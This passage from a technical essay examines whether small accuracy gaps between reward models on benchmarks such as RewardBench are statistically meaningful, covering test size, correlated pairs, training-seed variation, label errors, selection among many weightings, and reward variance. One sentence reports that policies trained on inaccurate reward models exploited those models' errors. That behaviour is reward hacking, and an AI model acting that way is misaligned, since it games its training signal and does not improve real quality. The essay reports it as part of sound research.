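A test can also be too small to find a real difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap δ at the usual 5% threshold, it needs about

n = 7.85 × d / δ²

pairs, where d is the share of pairs on which the models disagree. If they disagree on 10%, a three-point gap takes about 870 pairs and a one-point gap about 7,850. If they disagree on only 2%, a one-point gap takes about 1,570. RewardBench's 740 safety pairs can reliably detect a gap of about 3.3 points when d is 10%. Miller works through a similar example for a three-point gap and recommends at least 1,000 questions for new tests.

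Larger benchmarks do not remove the problem if the gaps are also smaller. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, applied this standard to two public leaderboards of language models. On one, 11 of 40 comparisons had too few questions for the size of the gap. On the other, which has 12,032 questions, so did four of the nine gaps between neighbours in the top ten. In a borderline case, a lead of 0.46 points on 10,042 questions had a p-value of 0.049 under the approximate test and 0.054 under the exact one. Whether that lead is significant at the 0.05 level depends on the test chosen, so it is weak evidence of a difference.

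Kotawala also warns that people can underestimate how many questions a test needs. Many calculators assume that each model answers a different set of questions, and a user may try to correct for this by multiplying the result by one minus the correlation. For accuracies of 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.3, doing this with three common tools gives 515 questions, but the right answer is 1,028.

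The formulas assume that the pairs are independent, which they often are not. RewardBench's coding subsets have 984 pairs drawn from 164 problems, each in six programming languages. A model that gets a problem wrong in Python may well get it wrong in Java. If results were identical across the six languages, the test would have only 164 independent pairs, and the true standard error would be 2.4 times the one calculated from 984. On a mathematics test with questions translated into several languages, Miller found that the correct standard error was 1.9 times the one that assumes independence. Treating each group of related pairs as a unit corrects for this. When Kotawala grouped questions by subject, the number of unresolved gaps in the top ten rose from four to six.

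These checks matter for the claim by Zhang and colleagues that their 7-billion-parameter SMORM beats a 70-billion-parameter HelpSteer2 model. The scores are 89.0 and 88.8. Both are averages of four RewardBench sections, and the standard error of such an average is a quarter of the square root of the sum of the sections' squared standard errors:

√(1.15² + 1.86² + 1.02² + 0.89²) / 4 = 0.64 points

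Difficult chat, with 456 pairs and many errors, contributes about half of the variance. A gap of 0.2 points is a third of one standard error, before allowing for the related coding pairs. The small model therefore did about as well as one ten times its size, which is impressive in itself. The evidence for gains from joint training is stronger, since even the smaller gain, 4.6 points, is more than five standard errors.

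### Training runs

A confidence interval based on one trained model describes only that model. Retraining the same design with a different random seed changes the order of the data and often the starting values of the heads, so the new model may score higher or lower. To claim that one weighting method beats another, a developer has to show that the gap is also large compared with this variation.

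A large test is still needed even when training is repeated. Wang gives the example of two models that each always give the same answer to the same question, one getting 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and the other 52. Repeated runs would show the same two-point lead every time, but a new set of 100 questions would typically shift either score by about five points.

The two sources of error add up. Suppose the paired standard error is 1.3 points, and each training run also shifts a model's score with a standard deviation of 1 point, for instance by making the model slightly more likely to favour refusals. With one run per method, the combined standard error is √(1.3² + 1² + 1²) = 1.9 points. A three-point gap then falls from 2.3 standard errors to 1.6. Averaging five runs per method raises it to 2.1.

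Shifts of that size are plausible for reward models, because the 1.2-point difference Eldagla and colleagues found between adapted and shared weights was within the variation between runs.

Weightings that use the same trained heads share the chance variation from training those heads, so less of this error enters the gap between them. The result may still hold only for that set of heads. The closest ENCORE comes to repeating the comparison is its second network. Equal weights led the overall-preference model by 21 pairs on the first network and trailed it by 19 on the second. The networks and the overall-preference models differ in more than the seed, but a developer starting from a third network would have little basis for predicting which method would win.

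### Wrong labels

Some test labels are wrong, and some pairs of responses have no right answer. According to *RewardBench*, accuracy on several older preference datasets cannot exceed 60% to 70% because the annotators disagreed so often.

Random label errors make real gaps look smaller. If a share e of the labels is wrong, regardless of what the models do, then

measured gap = (1 − 2e) × true gap

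With 10% wrong labels, a true gap of 3 points appears as 2.4. Wrong labels don't change the number of disagreements between the two models, because when the models disagree, one of them matches the label whether or not the label is correct. The test set therefore has to be 1/(1 − 2e)² times as large, where e is the fraction of wrong labels. This is 1.6 times for 10% wrong labels and 6.3 times for 30%.

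Labelling errors that favour one model are more dangerous, since they can create a gap or reverse it. Correcting one label on a disputed pair takes a point from one model and gives it to the other, which changes the lead by two pairs. Nine mistaken labels in ENCORE's favour would therefore be enough to account for its 17-pair lead on Do Not Answer. The only real protection is to read the disputed pairs, which would take an afternoon because there are at most 39.

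### Choosing the best of many weightings

When a developer tries many weightings and reports the best, part of the reported score is luck. If 20 weightings are equally good and their errors are independent, the highest score will be about 1.9 standard errors above the true accuracy on average. On 740 pairs at 85.5% accuracy, that is 2.4 points, most of the gap between equal weights and ENCORE. The average excess is 1.2 standard errors with 5 weightings and 2.5 with 100.

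Weightings of the same heads make many of the same errors, which reduces the bonus from choosing the highest-scoring one. If the errors of any two weightings have correlation r, the bonus is multiplied by √(1 − r). For 20 weightings that disagree on 2.5% of pairs, r is about 0.9 and the bonus is about 0.8 points, so most of a half-point or one-point gain could still be luck.

Fresh test pairs remove the bonus completely. Without them, the developer can demand stronger evidence. The simplest way is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. For 20 comparisons, z has to reach 3.0, and ENCORE's 22-pair lead would pass only if the two weightings disagreed on 53 pairs or fewer. The correction is stricter than necessary when the weightings are similar, and it works only if the developer reports how many weightings they tried.

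### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

Even a real gain in accuracy may not produce a better policy. In reinforcement learning, the policy learns from differences in score between the answers it is likely to write. If a reward model ranks those answers perfectly but gives them almost the same score, the policy has little to learn from.

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove a lower bound on the time a policy needs to improve by a given amount. The bound grows as the variance of the scores the reward model gives the policy's outputs shrinks. It is proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3, so dividing the variance by eight doubles the bound.

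They tested this with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy and used ArmoRM's scores as the true measure of quality. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of answers from the policy and from UltraFeedback. They also made a perfectly accurate reward model with low spread by squeezing ArmoRM's scores together without changing their order. They put all the scores on the same overall scale before using them.

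| Reward | Variance on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect order, low spread | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate model with low variance improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of epochs, one of the trained models improved the policy more than ArmoRM itself did, although ArmoRM's scores defined true quality. Across the six reward models, the improvement in true quality after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the improvement best, with a correlation of 0.94.

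The negative correlation is weak evidence about ordinary reward models, because it comes from only six models, one of which was built to be accurate and slow. Accuracy also matters more as training continues. With an inaccurate reward model, true quality levelled off sooner and sometimes fell as the policy exploited the reward model's errors. In another experiment with publicly available reward models, training with the highest-variance model raised that model's own scores the most but did not produce the best policies, because the model was inaccurate.

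Preference weights affect the spread of the total score. For two standardised heads with a correlation of −0.5, the equally weighted total has a variance of only 0.25, compared with 1 for either head. Multiplying all the scores by two restores the average spread, but the total will still vary least on prompts where the dimensions conflict most. Razin and colleagues did not vary preference weights, but their result suggests that a policy would learn slowly on those prompts. A developer can check this by sampling several answers per prompt from the policy and comparing the variance of the total under each weighting.

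Best-of-n avoids the problem because it uses only the order of the scores. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it. This fits the finding that scores on *RewardBench 2* predict best-of-n results better than reinforcement learning results. A small, well-established gain in accuracy is therefore worth more for selecting among finished answers than for training a policy.

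### Gains that miss the quality in question

A higher benchmark score may also not improve the quality a developer cares about. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) compared RewardBench scores with social behaviour in 24 models. The scores had a correlation of 0.80 with average accuracy on safety, moral norms and ethical reasoning, 0.56 with avoiding racial stereotypes, and 0.52 with avoiding religious ones. For gender stereotypes the correlation was −0.37, which was not significant, and for the size of gender bias on a separate test it was −0.09.

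Even the positive results for race and religion come mostly from differences between model families. Within a family, a higher score was not associated with fewer stereotypes. A developer who gains two points by changing the weights on a given network should not expect the gain to come with less bias.

Single averages hid some of these biases. Skywork-8B, a high-scoring model, chose the stereotype in 64% of the gender pairs and only 40% of the religion pairs, although its overall rate of about half looks neutral. ArmoRM showed almost no bias on a test that swaps male and female pronouns, but it preferred the stereotype in two thirds of the gender pairs on the other test. A developer who wants less gender bias has to measure it directly on more than one test.

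The wording of a test prompt can change accuracy by more than any of the gaps between weightings. Of the five models that Ghazaryan and Dönmez studied closely, the one with the highest RewardBench score got 39.4% of pairs about everyday morality right when the prompt asked a generic question, and 99.6% when it gave an explicit instruction. Comparisons between models therefore need the same prompt format, and a small gap should persist when the prompt is reasonably reworded.

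### Reading a reported gap

The z values below assume that the two models disagree on 10% of pairs. At 5% they would be 1.4 times as large, and at 20% smaller by the same factor. The conclusions apply to a single comparison chosen in advance, with independent test pairs.

| Gap in accuracy | Test pairs | Lead, in pairs | z | Warranted conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 740 | 4 | 0.4 | Treat the models as tied |
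| 1 point | 740 | 7 | 0.9 | Treat the models as tied |
| 1 point | 2,985 | 30 | 1.7 | A reason to test on more pairs, but not to switch models |
| 1 point | 10,000 | 100 | 3.2 | Real for these two trained models, though another training run could reverse it |
| 2 points | 740 | 15 | 1.7 | A reason to test on more pairs, but not to switch models |
| 2 points | 2,985 | 60 | 3.5 | Real for these two trained models; repeat the training before crediting the method |
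| 3 points | 740 | 22 | 2.6 | Probably real, unless it is the best of many attempts; check whether one subset supplies most of it |
| 5 points | 740 | 37 | 4.3 | Too large to blame on the choice of test pairs; look for differences in training data or biased labels |
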